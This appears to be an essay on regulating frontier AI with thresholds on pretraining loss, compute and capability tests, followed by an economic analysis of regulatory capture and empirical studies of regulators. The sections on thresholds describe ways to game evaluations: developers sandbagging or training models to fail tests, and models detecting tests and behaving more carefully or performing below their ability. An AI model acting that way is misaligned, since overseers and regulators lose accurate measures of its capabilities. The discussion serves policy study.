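Kaplan's best evidence for the first drawback comes from OpenAI's curve. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026) also reports these scores in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

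| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, and large-scale reinforcement learning accounts for much of the 22-point gap between their capability scores. A loss threshold of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, yet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively. A safety limit needs an upper bound on a model's abilities, but Kaplan concludes that loss provides only a lower bound.

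Loss still carries a good deal of information. Among the Claude models released in 2026, Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, Fable 5.1 had 0.248 and 174.6, Opus 5.5 had 0.243 and 177.4, and Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and 179.4. Models with lower loss scored higher, though not in proportion, since the smallest fall in loss came with the largest gain in score.

The most useful estimate of how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download and measure, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its perplexity before reinforcement learning. Among models with equal perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models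 overall. If the same held for the leading laboratories, a limit on perplexity would slow progress to about half its usual speed.

Ivanov is unsure that the half-speed estimate would hold under a limit, and one reason to doubt it is that developers built all 19 models when no limit existed and they could improve both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Under a limit, they would move people and computers from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would probably speed up progress at a fixed perplexity. Half speed is therefore closer to the best case than to a forecast, though even a smaller slowdown might be worth having.

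The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers could deliberately raise the measured loss. They could change how they reduce the learning rate near the end of pretraining, train the model on an extra objective besides predicting the next token, or leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. Each can raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse after reinforcement learning. A developer could also move some ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement. Customers never see the pretraining loss, so raising it would barely affect sales.

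*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that at once, but might miss a milder version. Suppose the model with a perplexity of 4 learned to give a probability of one in a billion to some unimportant kind of token that makes up 1 percent of the test text. Its loss would rise from 1.39 to 1.58 and its perplexity to about 4.9, but its users would hardly notice.

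Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nevertheless support a perplexity limit. They argue that it is harder to game than a developer's promise to write a viable safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough), because the promise involves no concrete metric. This seems right, since an outsider with access can recompute perplexity but has to weigh every step of a safety case.

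Larsen and colleagues say that, unless everyone relies on the companies' good faith, competent technical auditors would have to read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability comes back. Some cases would be unclear even then. If a company switched from predicting one token at a time to predicting several, for good engineering reasons, its loss would no longer measure the same thing, and somebody would have to decide whether that counts as gaming. Applying the limit would therefore take some judgment, though less than deciding whether a model is safe.

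The third drawback Kaplan gives is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and if one rewards the wrong thing, intense training amplifies the mistake. Kaplan also compares four Claude models that went through post-training together. The larger models misbehaved less on an automated audit, with scores of 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 from the smallest pretrained model to the largest.

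The evidence covers only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. The best-behaved model, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could explain part of its good score. There is also a real risk on the other side, since OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or a monitoring program to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. The evidence doesn't settle which danger is greater, but it gives a regulator that limits pretraining a reason to watch reinforcement learning.

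Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could spend the time under a limit improving their training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress that companies have discovered but not yet used. A thief could pass it to a rival, or a company could use it all at once when the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well, though they think the simple limit is better than none if a reasonable third party oversees it.

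### Tests of dangerous abilities

Capability tests come closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. Some developers have published safety frameworks that list the capabilities they will test for and explain how the results affect release decisions. Under these frameworks, the company that wants to release the model also sets the threshold and usually runs the test.

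A model's score on a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting the model to perform as well as it can. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) treats the gains from better prompts, tools and supporting software as important enough to need separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Suppose a law restricts any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks. A model might solve 35 percent with a plain prompt and 65 percent with good tools and a month of an engineer's work. A developer that stops after the plain prompt can truthfully report 35 percent, but criminals who later get hold of the model will have no reason to stop there. The law could require "reasonable" elicitation, but somebody would have to judge whether the developer had met that standard.

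A developer can also get under a capability threshold by repeating the test. If the threshold is set at half of the tasks, a model that solves 52 percent of them in the long run will, by chance, fall below it about one time in three on a test of 50 tasks drawn at random. A developer that runs five such tests and submits only the lowest result, with its genuine log, has an 87 percent chance of getting under the threshold. The regulator can prevent this only if it knows how many tests the developer ran.

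Training towards a test can distort the score in either direction. If a high score brings restrictions, a developer can train the model to fail or refuse the kinds of question in the test while it still answers similar questions that are worded differently. If the law requires a high score, for example on refusing harmful requests, training on similar requests can raise the score by more than it improves the model's behaviour outside the test. Keeping the questions secret makes both harder, but they don't stay secret for long if the model runs on the developer's own servers, where its staff can read what the testers typed.

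Test results can be distorted without the developer intending it. A model may detect signs that a task is artificial and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It might act more carefully in a test of its conduct, or perform below its ability in a test of its capabilities. Repeating the test won't reveal this, because the model can detect the same signs again.

Low scores are also becoming rarer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that leading companies justify releasing models partly by putting upper bounds on their risk. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task probably can't do the hard version. Once a model passes the easy version, the test no longer rules anything out, and the tester has to build a harder one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has argued that capability-based rules depend on accurate evaluations,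 and that evaluations are not on track to fill that role.

Kaplan prefers a broad capability index to loss partly because the index is harder to game. To lower its score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. This argument is good for general ability, which customers pay for, but weaker for a narrow test of, say, weapons knowledge, because few customers would miss that knowledge. The argument also assumes that the tester tries hard. A company that tests its model lazily gets a low score and still sells the good product.

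### Which number is hardest to game

Loss is the easiest of the three thresholds to game, since a developer can worsen it with almost no effort or expense. A broad capability test is the hardest to game if a skilled outsider runs it, but hardly harder than loss if the developer does. Compute falls in between. Faking the count would mean faking bills and contracts, while lowering it honestly takes research that developers want to do anyway.

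Gaming is easiest to detect when the threshold is based on compute, because the chips and electricity leave records outside the company. Loss thresholds are the next easiest to check, if auditors can see the code, the data and the pretrained model. Capability thresholds are the hardest to police, because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the capability or that nobody has pushed it hard enough.

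Capability tests track risk most closely, followed by loss and then compute, but the closer measures are harder to check. An agency without technical staff could check a compute count against electricity bills. For a loss limit, it would need auditors who can read training code, and for a capability test, it would need people who can get the model to perform as well as its developer can.

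## How a regulator is captured: the Laffont–Tirole model

People skilled enough to bring out everything an AI model can do will learn things about it that no legislator knows. If their findings would delay a release, the developer has a reason to want them to keep quiet. Economists now explain much of regulatory capture by this incentive to suppress information, although information played little part in their original theory.

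George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and mostly benefit from it. An industry may want subsidies, a barrier against newcomers, restrictions on rival products, or help keeping prices up. Stigler thought most industries would prefer the barrier to a subsidy, because newcomers would soon claim a share of the subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, American states tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where the average railway haul was short, and where trucks were therefore taking the most business from the railways.

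Voters tolerate such favours because each one costs a voter little, and tracking them all would take a lot of time. The firms are few, and each gains enough to make lobbying worthwhile. Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but people have associated the idea with him ever since.

This account has a gap. If a legislature wanted to stop an agency from favouring an industry, and knew as much as the agency did, it could order the right decision, and the agency would have no favours to sell. The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole filled the gap in *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991) by assuming that the agency knows something the legislature doesn't, so a firm can pay the agency to conceal it. The working-paper version (Laffont and Tirole, 1988)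 contains the full derivation.

### A firm with something to hide

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm supplies something the public needs, Congress pays for it, and an agency investigates the firm for Congress. The firm's cost equals its type minus its effort. The type is what the work would cost if the managers made no special effort, and it depends on the technology the firm happens to have. Effort lowers the cost but burdens the managers, and each extra unit burdens them more than the last. Congress can see the final cost but not the type or the effort.

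Suppose an inefficient firm has a type of 3 and an efficient firm a type of 2.5, in millions of dollars. Effort e costs the managers e²/2, and each unit of effort saves 1. The best level is therefore e = 1, beyond which extra effort would cost the managers more than it saves. At that level, an inefficient firm delivers at a cost of 2. Congress reimburses the 2 and adds 0.5 to compensate the managers for their effort.

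An efficient firm can also deliver for 2, but it needs an effort of only 0.5 to do so, which costs its managers 0.125. If it passes itself off as inefficient, it collects the same 0.5 and keeps 0.375 as extra profit. Economists call this an information rent, because the firm earns it only while Congress can't tell the types apart. For any effort e that Congress asks of a firm claiming to be inefficient, the rent is

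e²/2 − (e − 0.5)²/2 = 0.5e − 0.125.

The rent is 0.375 at e = 1 and 0.175 at e = 0.6. It grows with e because the efficient firm's head start of 0.5 saves its managers more when the target is more demanding.

The agency has the time and expertise to investigate the firm's technology, and it sometimes finds proof of the firm's type. It can give this proof to Congress or claim that it found nothing, but it can't forge proof. If Congress sees proof that the firm is efficient, the firm loses its rent, because Congress then pays only for the effort the firm makes. The rent is therefore what an efficient firm gains if the agency hides the proof. An inefficient firm loses nothing when its type is proven, because it earns no rent.

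In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm can reward the agency's officials for staying silent, but the reward costs the firm more than it is worth to them. If the transfer cost is 0.5, the firm spends $1.50 to give officials something they value at $1. Part of the gap comes from the risk of prosecution. Officials would also rather have cash than dinners of the same price, and some have moral objections that the firm must overcome.

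### The price of silence

An efficient firm facing e = 1 will spend up to 0.375 to keep the proof from Congress. After the transfer cost, that is worth 0.375/1.5, or 0.25, to the agency. Congress can prevent the deal by paying the agency at least 0.25 more for proof of efficiency than for an empty report. In general, Congress prevents collusion when

reward for reporting ≥ stake / (1 + transfer cost).

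At e = 0.6, the stake is 0.175 and the required reward falls to about 0.117.

A smaller reward may achieve nothing. If Congress offers the regulator 0.1 when the condition calls for 0.25, the firm can match the offer at a cost of 0.15 and still come out 0.225 ahead. Congress gets no report, and the only change is that the firm pays more for the regulator's silence.

Something like this happened in Pakistan, where Khan, Khwaja and Olken worked with the government of Punjab to test performance pay for property tax collectors (*Tax Farming Redux*, 2015). They randomly assigned 218 of the province's 482 tax units to one of three bonus schemes. Each three-person team received, on average, 30 percent of what it collected above a benchmark, and many collectors at least doubled their salaries. After two years, tax revenue had grown 46 percent faster in those units than in the others.

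Nearly all the extra money came from a few valuable properties that the collectors reassessed, on the whole accurately. Most other owners paid no more tax than before. In a survey, they put the usual bribe for a property like theirs about 32 percent higher than owners did in units without bonuses.

The condition above helps explain why the bonuses didn't end the bribery. An owner who hides $100 of tax saves $100, while the team gives up a bonus of about $30 by keeping quiet. The bonus therefore prevents the bribe only if the owner must spend more than $3.33 to give the team a dollar's worth of bribe, which is a transfer cost above 2.33. Most owners' transfer costs were probably lower. Khan and colleagues studied tax collection in a place where bribery was already common, so the percentages won't carry over to a technical regulator, but the experiment suggests that a reward below the stake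 can make collusion more expensive without ending it.

### Paying the agency or shrinking the stake

Congress can also reduce the stake by asking the firm for less effort when the agency reports nothing. In practice, it would reimburse a larger share of the firm's actual costs. This gives managers less reason to save money, which economists call a low-powered incentive. It also makes it less profitable for an efficient firm to pose as inefficient.

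To see what Congress would choose, suppose that 60 percent of firms are efficient and that the agency finds proof two times out of three. Suppose also that raising a dollar in taxes costs the public an extra 30 cents, because taxes discourage useful activity. Laffont and Tirole mention a similar figure for the United States. Their Congress counts the firm's profit and the officials' pay as part of the public good, so moving a dollar from taxpayers to the firm loses only the 30 cents. The table gives the average loss per firm, in thousands of dollars, compared with what a Congress that knew everything would achieve.

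| Effort asked when the agency reports nothing | Savings lost | Tax burden of the firm's rent | Tax burden of the agency's rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 52.5 |
| 0.83 | 2.5 | 17.4 | 23.2 | 43.1 |
| 0.60 | 13.9 | 10.5 | 14.0 | 38.4 |

If officials were incorruptible, Congress could ignore the rewards column, and the best of the three effort levels would be 0.83, with a loss of 19.9. Because officials can be bribed, the best level is about 0.6. Congress accepts a less efficient industry so that the firm has less to gain from bribing officials, and it still pays the agency 0.117 for each proof that the firm is efficient.

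In this solution nobody pays a bribe, because Congress has made bribery not worthwhile. The public still loses through rewards and wasted effort. Laffont and Tirole compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, and the rules that organisations adopt to prevent it to the larger part underwater. The efficient firm would also be better off if everyone knew it couldn't bribe anybody. When the agency finds nothing, the firm's rent is 0.175, compared with 0.29 if officials were incorruptible.

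The most general of the four results in Laffont and Tirole's abstract is that organisations respond to the possibility of capture by reducing the stakes that interest groups have in regulation. The weaker cost incentives in the table are a special case, which the abstract lists separately as the response to the threat that an agency will protect producers.

Weak cost incentives have another advantage, unrelated to bribery. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize in economics, explains that a firm with strong reasons to cut costs may also cut quality if customers can't judge it before they buy. Customers often can't judge safety in advance. The Academy also reports that American telephone companies under price caps, which let a firm keep what it saves, charged lower rates and reported higher profits than companies whose prices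 followed their costs. These studies support the theory's claims about rents and effort but don't test its claims about collusion.

The third result concerns a firm that serves two groups of customers, one of which costs more to serve. Only the firm and its customers know which. If prices follow costs, the expensive group can pay the firm to misreport which group is which. When the cost difference is small, Congress does best to set a single price, so that nobody gains from a false report. When the difference is large, lying costs the firm more and a single price would be too wasteful, so Congress does better with separate prices. Like a mechanical trigger, a single price leaves out information that would improve the decision, because using it would give someone a reason to distort it.

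Laffont and Tirole's fourth result is that an interest group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, by which they mean regulation by a Congress that knows little about the industry. An agency that can hide evidence but not forge it is useful only to groups that want Congress to stay uninformed. One example is residents who live near a polluting plant. An uninformed Congress settles for less output from an inefficient firm, and less output means less pollution, so the residents would pay the agency to hide proof that the firm is inefficient. Suppose instead that output is fixed and the residents want the firm to install more pollution controls. A better-informed Congress would order more of them, so the residents would have no reason to pay the agency to hide evidence.

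If the public can do without inefficient firms, Congress can take the more drastic step of refusing to deal with any firm that claims to be inefficient. An efficient firm then gains nothing from making that claim, so it has no reason to pay the agency to stay silent. Laffont and Tirole describe this as an extreme absence of agency discretion, because they measure discretion by how much the government's decisions respond to the agency's reports. The option becomes more attractive as interest groups grow stronger.

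A mechanical trigger leaves an agency no discretion, but firms may still have a reason to bribe an official who has to certify the number. A sharp threshold makes firms bunch beneath it, and it also gives them more to gain from a false measurement than a gradual charge would. In the earlier example, where every product scoring above 100 needed a licence that cost 8, a firm at 101 would gain 8 if the inspector wrote down 100. With a transfer cost of 0.5, the law would need to pay the inspector 5.33 to report the true score. If the charge instead rose by 0.2 a point, the firm would gain only 0.2 from the same lie.

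### Evidence of danger before a release

Suppose the agency tests AI models before release, and the proof it may find is an authenticated log of a model doing something dangerous. The collusion condition applies here only by analogy, because Laffont and Tirole's results don't cover dangerous products. In their model, the firm doesn't choose its type, and the public loses only money when the agency hides the proof.

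Suppose a release is worth $500 million to a developer, and the law imposes a delay costing it $200 million if the agency reports a dangerous result. The agency's silence would then save the developer $200 million. With a transfer cost of 0.5, the agency would need a reward of about $133 million to report the result, and it is hard to imagine a legislature paying its inspectors that much. If the delay were shorter and cost $30 million, the required reward would be $20 million.

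The shorter delay also deters the developer less, because it lowers the stake. Suppose that making the AI model safe before the test would cost $60 million, and that the agency finds evidence against half of all dangerous models and reports whatever it finds. With the long delay, a dangerous model costs its developer $100 million on average, so the developer saves money by making it safe. With the short delay, the average cost is only $15 million, so the developer saves money by leaving the model as it is. Officials would have little reason to take bribes, but more models would be dangerous.

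For deterrence to work in this example, the delay must cost at least $120 million, so the reward must be at least $80 million. In general, if safety costs c and the agency finds evidence with probability p, the delay must cost at least c/p, and the reward must be at least c/p divided by one plus the transfer cost. Better detection therefore lowers both minimums. If the agency caught nine in ten dangerous models, a delay costing $67 million would be enough to deter, and the reward could fall to $44 million. Laffont and Tirole take the chance of finding proof as given, and suggest that it depends on the agency's investigation budget.

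A legislature could follow the original more closely by changing what happens when the agency reports nothing, as Congress does in the table to shrink the stake. It might allow only a limited release, worth $400 million, for any AI model that the agency has neither cleared nor condemned. A dangerous result would still leave the developer with $300 million, so the stake would fall from $200 million to $100 million. Deterrence would also fall, to an average of $50 million, which is less than the cost of safety. Developers of safe models would each lose $100 million unless they could prove their models were safe, and a log of good behavior is much weaker evidence of safety than a log of bad behavior is of danger.

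It is therefore far from clear that a safety regulator should lower the stakes as readily as Congress does in the Laffont–Tirole model. In the model, lower stakes reduce efficiency, and the table compares that loss with taxes. If lowering the stakes would risk a serious accident, a legislature may prefer to keep them high and spend more on detection and on the officials.

The fourth result seems to carry over more easily. A developer with a bad test result can gain from an agency's silence, while a campaign group that wants regulators to act on dangerous results cannot. As long as the evidence can be hidden but not forged, the pressure on an honest safety agency to keep quiet comes mostly from developers.

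### Favours without a deal

Laffont and Tirole note that officials seldom take cash. They give more weight to the jobs officials hope to get later from the firms they regulate, to personal friendships, and to an agency's wish for a quiet life, which a firm can grant by not criticising it in public. Firms can also work through elected politicians with influence over the agency. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that an officer who is too strict with contractors may damage his chances of a second career.

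In the model, all of this goes into the transfer cost, and the firm and the agency make a secret agreement that both will keep. An official who hopes for a job usually has no such agreement. The firm could fail to return the favour once the official has left government, which should make the official's silence harder to buy. But the hope of a job can also influence an official without any offer. The official may go easy on every firm that might one day be hiring, and the firm that eventually hires them may get a useful employee at the normal salary.

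In that case, the condition can understate what Congress has to pay. If the job is worth 0.3 to the official and costs the firm nothing extra, the reward has to be 0.3 whether the firm's stake is 0.375 or 0.175. Reducing the stake would then do little good unless it also made the firm less interested in hiring friendly officials.

Threats have a similar effect. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the field, discusses coercive pressure on regulators alongside bribes, revolving doors and lobbying with information. A believable threat of a lawsuit or a smear campaign may cost a firm almost nothing, because the firm has to carry it out only if the official resists, whereas it has to deliver a promised favour when the official gives in.

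The condition doesn't apply to officials who sincerely share the industry's outlook. James Kwak, a law professor, calls this cultural capture. An official who has spent years among AI developers may see a worrying log, consider it normal, and take no action. A reward for reporting danger might make the official look again, but the official isn't knowingly hiding anything in return for a favor.

### When the evidence is soft

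The rewards also depend on the assumption that nobody can forge the evidence. If officials could do so, a reward of 0.25 for proof that a firm is efficient would tempt them to forge it against inefficient firms. They could also threaten to do so unless the firm paid them, and the reward would make the threat more believable.

An authenticated log protects against crude forgery, but somebody still has to decide whether a model that solves 35 percent of a set of hacking tasks is dangerous, and two officials can reach opposite conclusions from the same result. Economists call a claim soft if nobody can prove it to an outsider. Laffont and Tirole found that soft information can overturn the conclusion that Congress should leave no room for side payments. In their example with two groups of customers, it can be better to let the cheap group pay the firm to tell the truth, because their money offsets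 what the expensive group would pay for a lie.

An official can also avoid finding evidence by testing as half-heartedly as a developer that wants a low score. Congress can give the agency a reason to look by paying it for proof, but Congress can't easily tell a lazy search from an honest one that found nothing. The problem gets worse when the developer can also hide things from the agency, whereas in the Laffont–Tirole model the agency either sees the truth or sees nothing.

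Laffont and Tirole also assume that Congress serves the public, which they call "clearly an oversimplification". A firm that can't afford to buy the agency might instead persuade legislators to cut the agency's rewards or budget. They suggest reading "the agency" as the agency together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" as everyone else. That helps if only the committee is captured. If the whole legislature is captured, nobody who serves the public is left to set the agency's rewards, and it may be safer to limit the regulator's powers. They discuss that possibility in a companion paper on regulatory institutions.

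### Proving that capture happened

The theory explains when a firm would want to buy a regulator's silence and what it would cost to prevent that. It doesn't show whether a particular agency has been bought, a question that Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars and journalists answer far too quickly. Almost every regulation benefits somebody, so Stigler's method of inferring a law's purpose from who gained will find winners whether or not the agency was captured.

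Carpenter and Moss require evidence of three things before they accept a claim of capture. The claimant must define the public interest specifically enough that others could show the definition is wrong. The claimant must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the claimant must show that the industry not only had a motive but acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

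Few famous cases of capture meet a strict standard of proof. Writers often quote an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to see things the railways' way. But the letter records only what one interested lawyer expected, so it doesn't show that the commission came to favor the railways. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's own example, is perhaps the strongest American case, but Carpenter and Moss consider the proof of industry action incomplete even there.

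The chip export licences of 2026 would not prove capture either. Nvidia lobbied and policy changed in its favour, but nobody has shown that the change harmed the public or how much of it the lobbying caused.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real capture. The Laffont–Tirole model suggests one way this could happen. If Congress adopts the model's optimal response to the risk of capture, no one pays a bribe and the agency reports honestly, so an investigator will find no suspicious action by the industry. The public still bears the loss from weaker incentives, which exist only because capture was possible. Carpenter and Moss complain that the books containing models of this kind offer no empirical tests, and that the models have little to do with the kinds of capture that matter most for policy. That seems a little harsh, because the model does describe an agency that withholds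 unwelcome evidence. This is close to what they call corrosive capture, where an industry gets regulators to weaken or neglect rules that protect the public. Stigler, by contrast, was mostly concerned with industries that wanted more regulation to keep out competitors.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong if the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely, and weak if the industry's influence reduces the regulation's benefits but leaves some. An AI agency that hid one dangerous result in ten might be weakly captured and still worth having, because it would act on the other nine. The case studies in their volume, on agencies from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, mostly found that courts, procedures and rival interests kept capture limited.

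## What regulators do with discretion: measured cases

Case studies like those in Carpenter and Moss's volume show in detail how an agency behaved, but rarely what it would have done with less discretion or different staff. To find that out, researchers need cases in which the decision-maker, or how much discretion they have, varies for reasons unrelated to the merits. An experiment can create this variation, and a staff rota or a new law sometimes creates it by accident.

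### Knowing whom to inspect

The environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chooses which factories its inspectors visit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants. A random draw, rather than officials, decided where the extra inspectors went.

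Plants that received the extra inspections complied only slightly more than the others did, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. The officials evidently knew something about which plants were the worst. That knowledge might come from earlier readings, neighbours' complaints or the type of industry, and a legislature would find it hard to write into a rule.

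When officials could choose which plants to inspect, they heavily targeted the ones they expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. In simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

Duflo and colleagues nevertheless describe the regulator's information as poor. A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters, and officials suspect 20 plants, 6 of them correctly. Twenty random visits would find 2 extreme polluters on average, while visiting the 20 suspects would find 6. The officials do three times as well as chance, but 14 of their visits find no extreme polluter, and they miss 4 of the worst plants. Better monitoring would help them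 more than taking away their discretion.

The threefold figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment that assumes the regulator tries to reduce pollution as much as it can. A corrupt official could use the same local knowledge to avoid inspecting plants that pay bribes. That can't have been the main pattern in Gujarat, since officials found more extreme violators than random selection did, but the averages could hide exceptions. The experiment also tested discretion only over which plants to visit. The emission limits were already fixed, so the result doesn't show whether inspectors should also decide how much pollution to allow.

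### One bank, two supervisors

American bank supervisors have discretion over the ratings they give banks. Every 12 or 18 months, examiners visit a bank and rate it from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give it an overall rating, which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may open branches or merge. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns at most state-chartered banks, because Congress wanted to spare those banks two examinations in the same year.

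Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, treated this rota as a natural experiment. A bank's condition doesn't determine whose turn it is, so if federal and state examiners applied the rules in the same way, a bank's rating should not, on average, change with the examiner. In the data for 1996 to 2010, the average rating got worse after federal visits and partly recovered after state ones. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades, and 69 percent of those that left a bank with a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades.

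Moving from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of its usual variation over time. The swings were modest because most examinations did not change the rating. The gap was widest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most discretion.

Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits during federal turns. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners were due, which suggests that banks were preparing their books for the stricter examiners. The true difference in strictness is therefore probably larger than the difference in ratings. The early changes also mean that firms can game an examiner's judgment, at least a little, if they know who is coming and when.

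To test which examiners were right when federal and state ratings differed, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened later. The gap between the ratings was larger in states where more banks failed, and in states where banks had more trouble repaying the money they received in the government's rescue after the 2008 crisis. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation wider was 40 percent more likely to later join the regulators' list of problem banks. Stricter federal supervision did not seem to slow lending.

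This evidence suggests that state examiners were too lenient and that problems went uncorrected for longer as a result. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim to have proved this, since states differ in many ways. They add that the best number of troubled banks is probably above zero, because banks that never take risks lend too little.

Agarwal and colleagues changed their explanation for the leniency between drafts. The 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* attributed some of it to capture by the industry. By 2013, they had found no support for corruption, including the hope of a job at a bank. State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high, and they were also more lenient where their departments lacked money and skilled staff. An official who spares a bank to protect local jobs looks, from outside, much like one who spares it in return for a favour, but the remedies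 differ. A bonus for reporting bad news, as in the Laffont–Tirole model, does little for an office with too few examiners to find the problems.

Alternating supervision between two agencies also weakened the stricter one. Before the reform, state and federal supervisors both oversaw these banks in every period. After they began to alternate, the banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar banks outside the scheme, and the banks held slightly less equity. The reform did reduce the banks' red tape, as intended.

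Firms can also choose their supervisor. Agarwal and colleagues mention Countrywide, a large mortgage lender that changed its legal form in 2007 and so came under a different federal agency. One of its previous supervisors had been looking harder at its property appraisals, and another had criticised a type of loan it sold. The rota shows how much the choice of supervisor can matter even when the written rules are identical.

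### Favours for employers and political friends

The hope of a later job seems to influence American patent examiners, though it seems not to have influenced bank examiners. Patent examiners decide largely alone, because supervisors rarely have time to check their work. Many leave after a few years to join law firms that file patent applications, usually for much more money. Before leaving, they judge applications from the firms they might join.

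Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent decisions to the examiners who made them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office distributes applications within narrow technical units more or less at random, so examiners can't pick out the strong applications from a favoured firm. On average, 63 percent of applications succeeded. After adjusting for how generous each examiner was overall and how successful each firm was overall, they found that the success rate was about 8.5 percentage points higher when the firm later hired the examiner.

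There could be an innocent reason. An examiner might admire a firm's work, and therefore both approve its applications and want to join it. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this in several ways:

- Examiners were also more generous, by about 5 points, to firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did.
- The favour to future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in years of weak growth.
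- Examiners who later joined law firms approved more applications from firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed in government did not.

None of these checks is conclusive alone, but admiration for a firm's work would not obviously rise and fall with the job market. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often than they cited comparable patents, and citations are a common but rough measure of an invention's importance.

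Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires a deal. An examiner only has to avoid annoying someone who may soon be considering them for a job. The collusion condition in the Laffont–Tirole model is a poor fit for this kind of influence.

Tabakovic and Wollmann also decline to recommend a ban on patent examiners moving to law firms. Patents granted by examiners who later made that move received 6 to 9 percent more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. The prospect of a better job may have attracted more able people or made them work harder, even though it biased some of their decisions. At another agency, that prospect may not make officials more lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, where law firms that defend companies tended to hire the harsher government lawyers.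 The firms may have preferred them because they had shown skill. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) likewise reports that the revolving door looks better or worse depending on the agency.

Patent examiners all had much the same discretion throughout, but a change in Hungarian law gave government buyers more. These buyers had mostly awarded contracts by open auction. From 2011, they could instead invite at least three firms of their choice and exclude all others if they themselves estimated that the contract would be worth less than 25 million forints (about $90,000).

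In *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, Szucs (2017) studied about 51,000 Hungarian contracts from 2009 to 2014, excluding construction, to which the threshold of 25 million forints did not apply. After the reform, there was a spike in contracts just below the threshold and a shortage just above it. Officials kept contracts under the threshold to avoid an auction, much as Nvidia had designed chips to fall under a threshold and avoid an official's decision.

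The spike makes the damage from discretion harder to measure. Contracts just below the line cost 9 percent more, relative to the buyer's estimate, than contracts just above it, and the winning firms were about 32 percent less productive. But the officials who moved their contracts below the line may have been the ones who would have chosen poor firms anyway. Szucs used the years before the reform to separate this selection from the effect of discretion itself. Discretion raised prices by 6 to 8 percent and lowered the winning firms' productivity by 10 to 12 percent, depending on the method. It therefore explains only about a third of the raw productivity gap. Most of the gap arose because the buyers who wanted discretion tended to choose less productive firms anyway.

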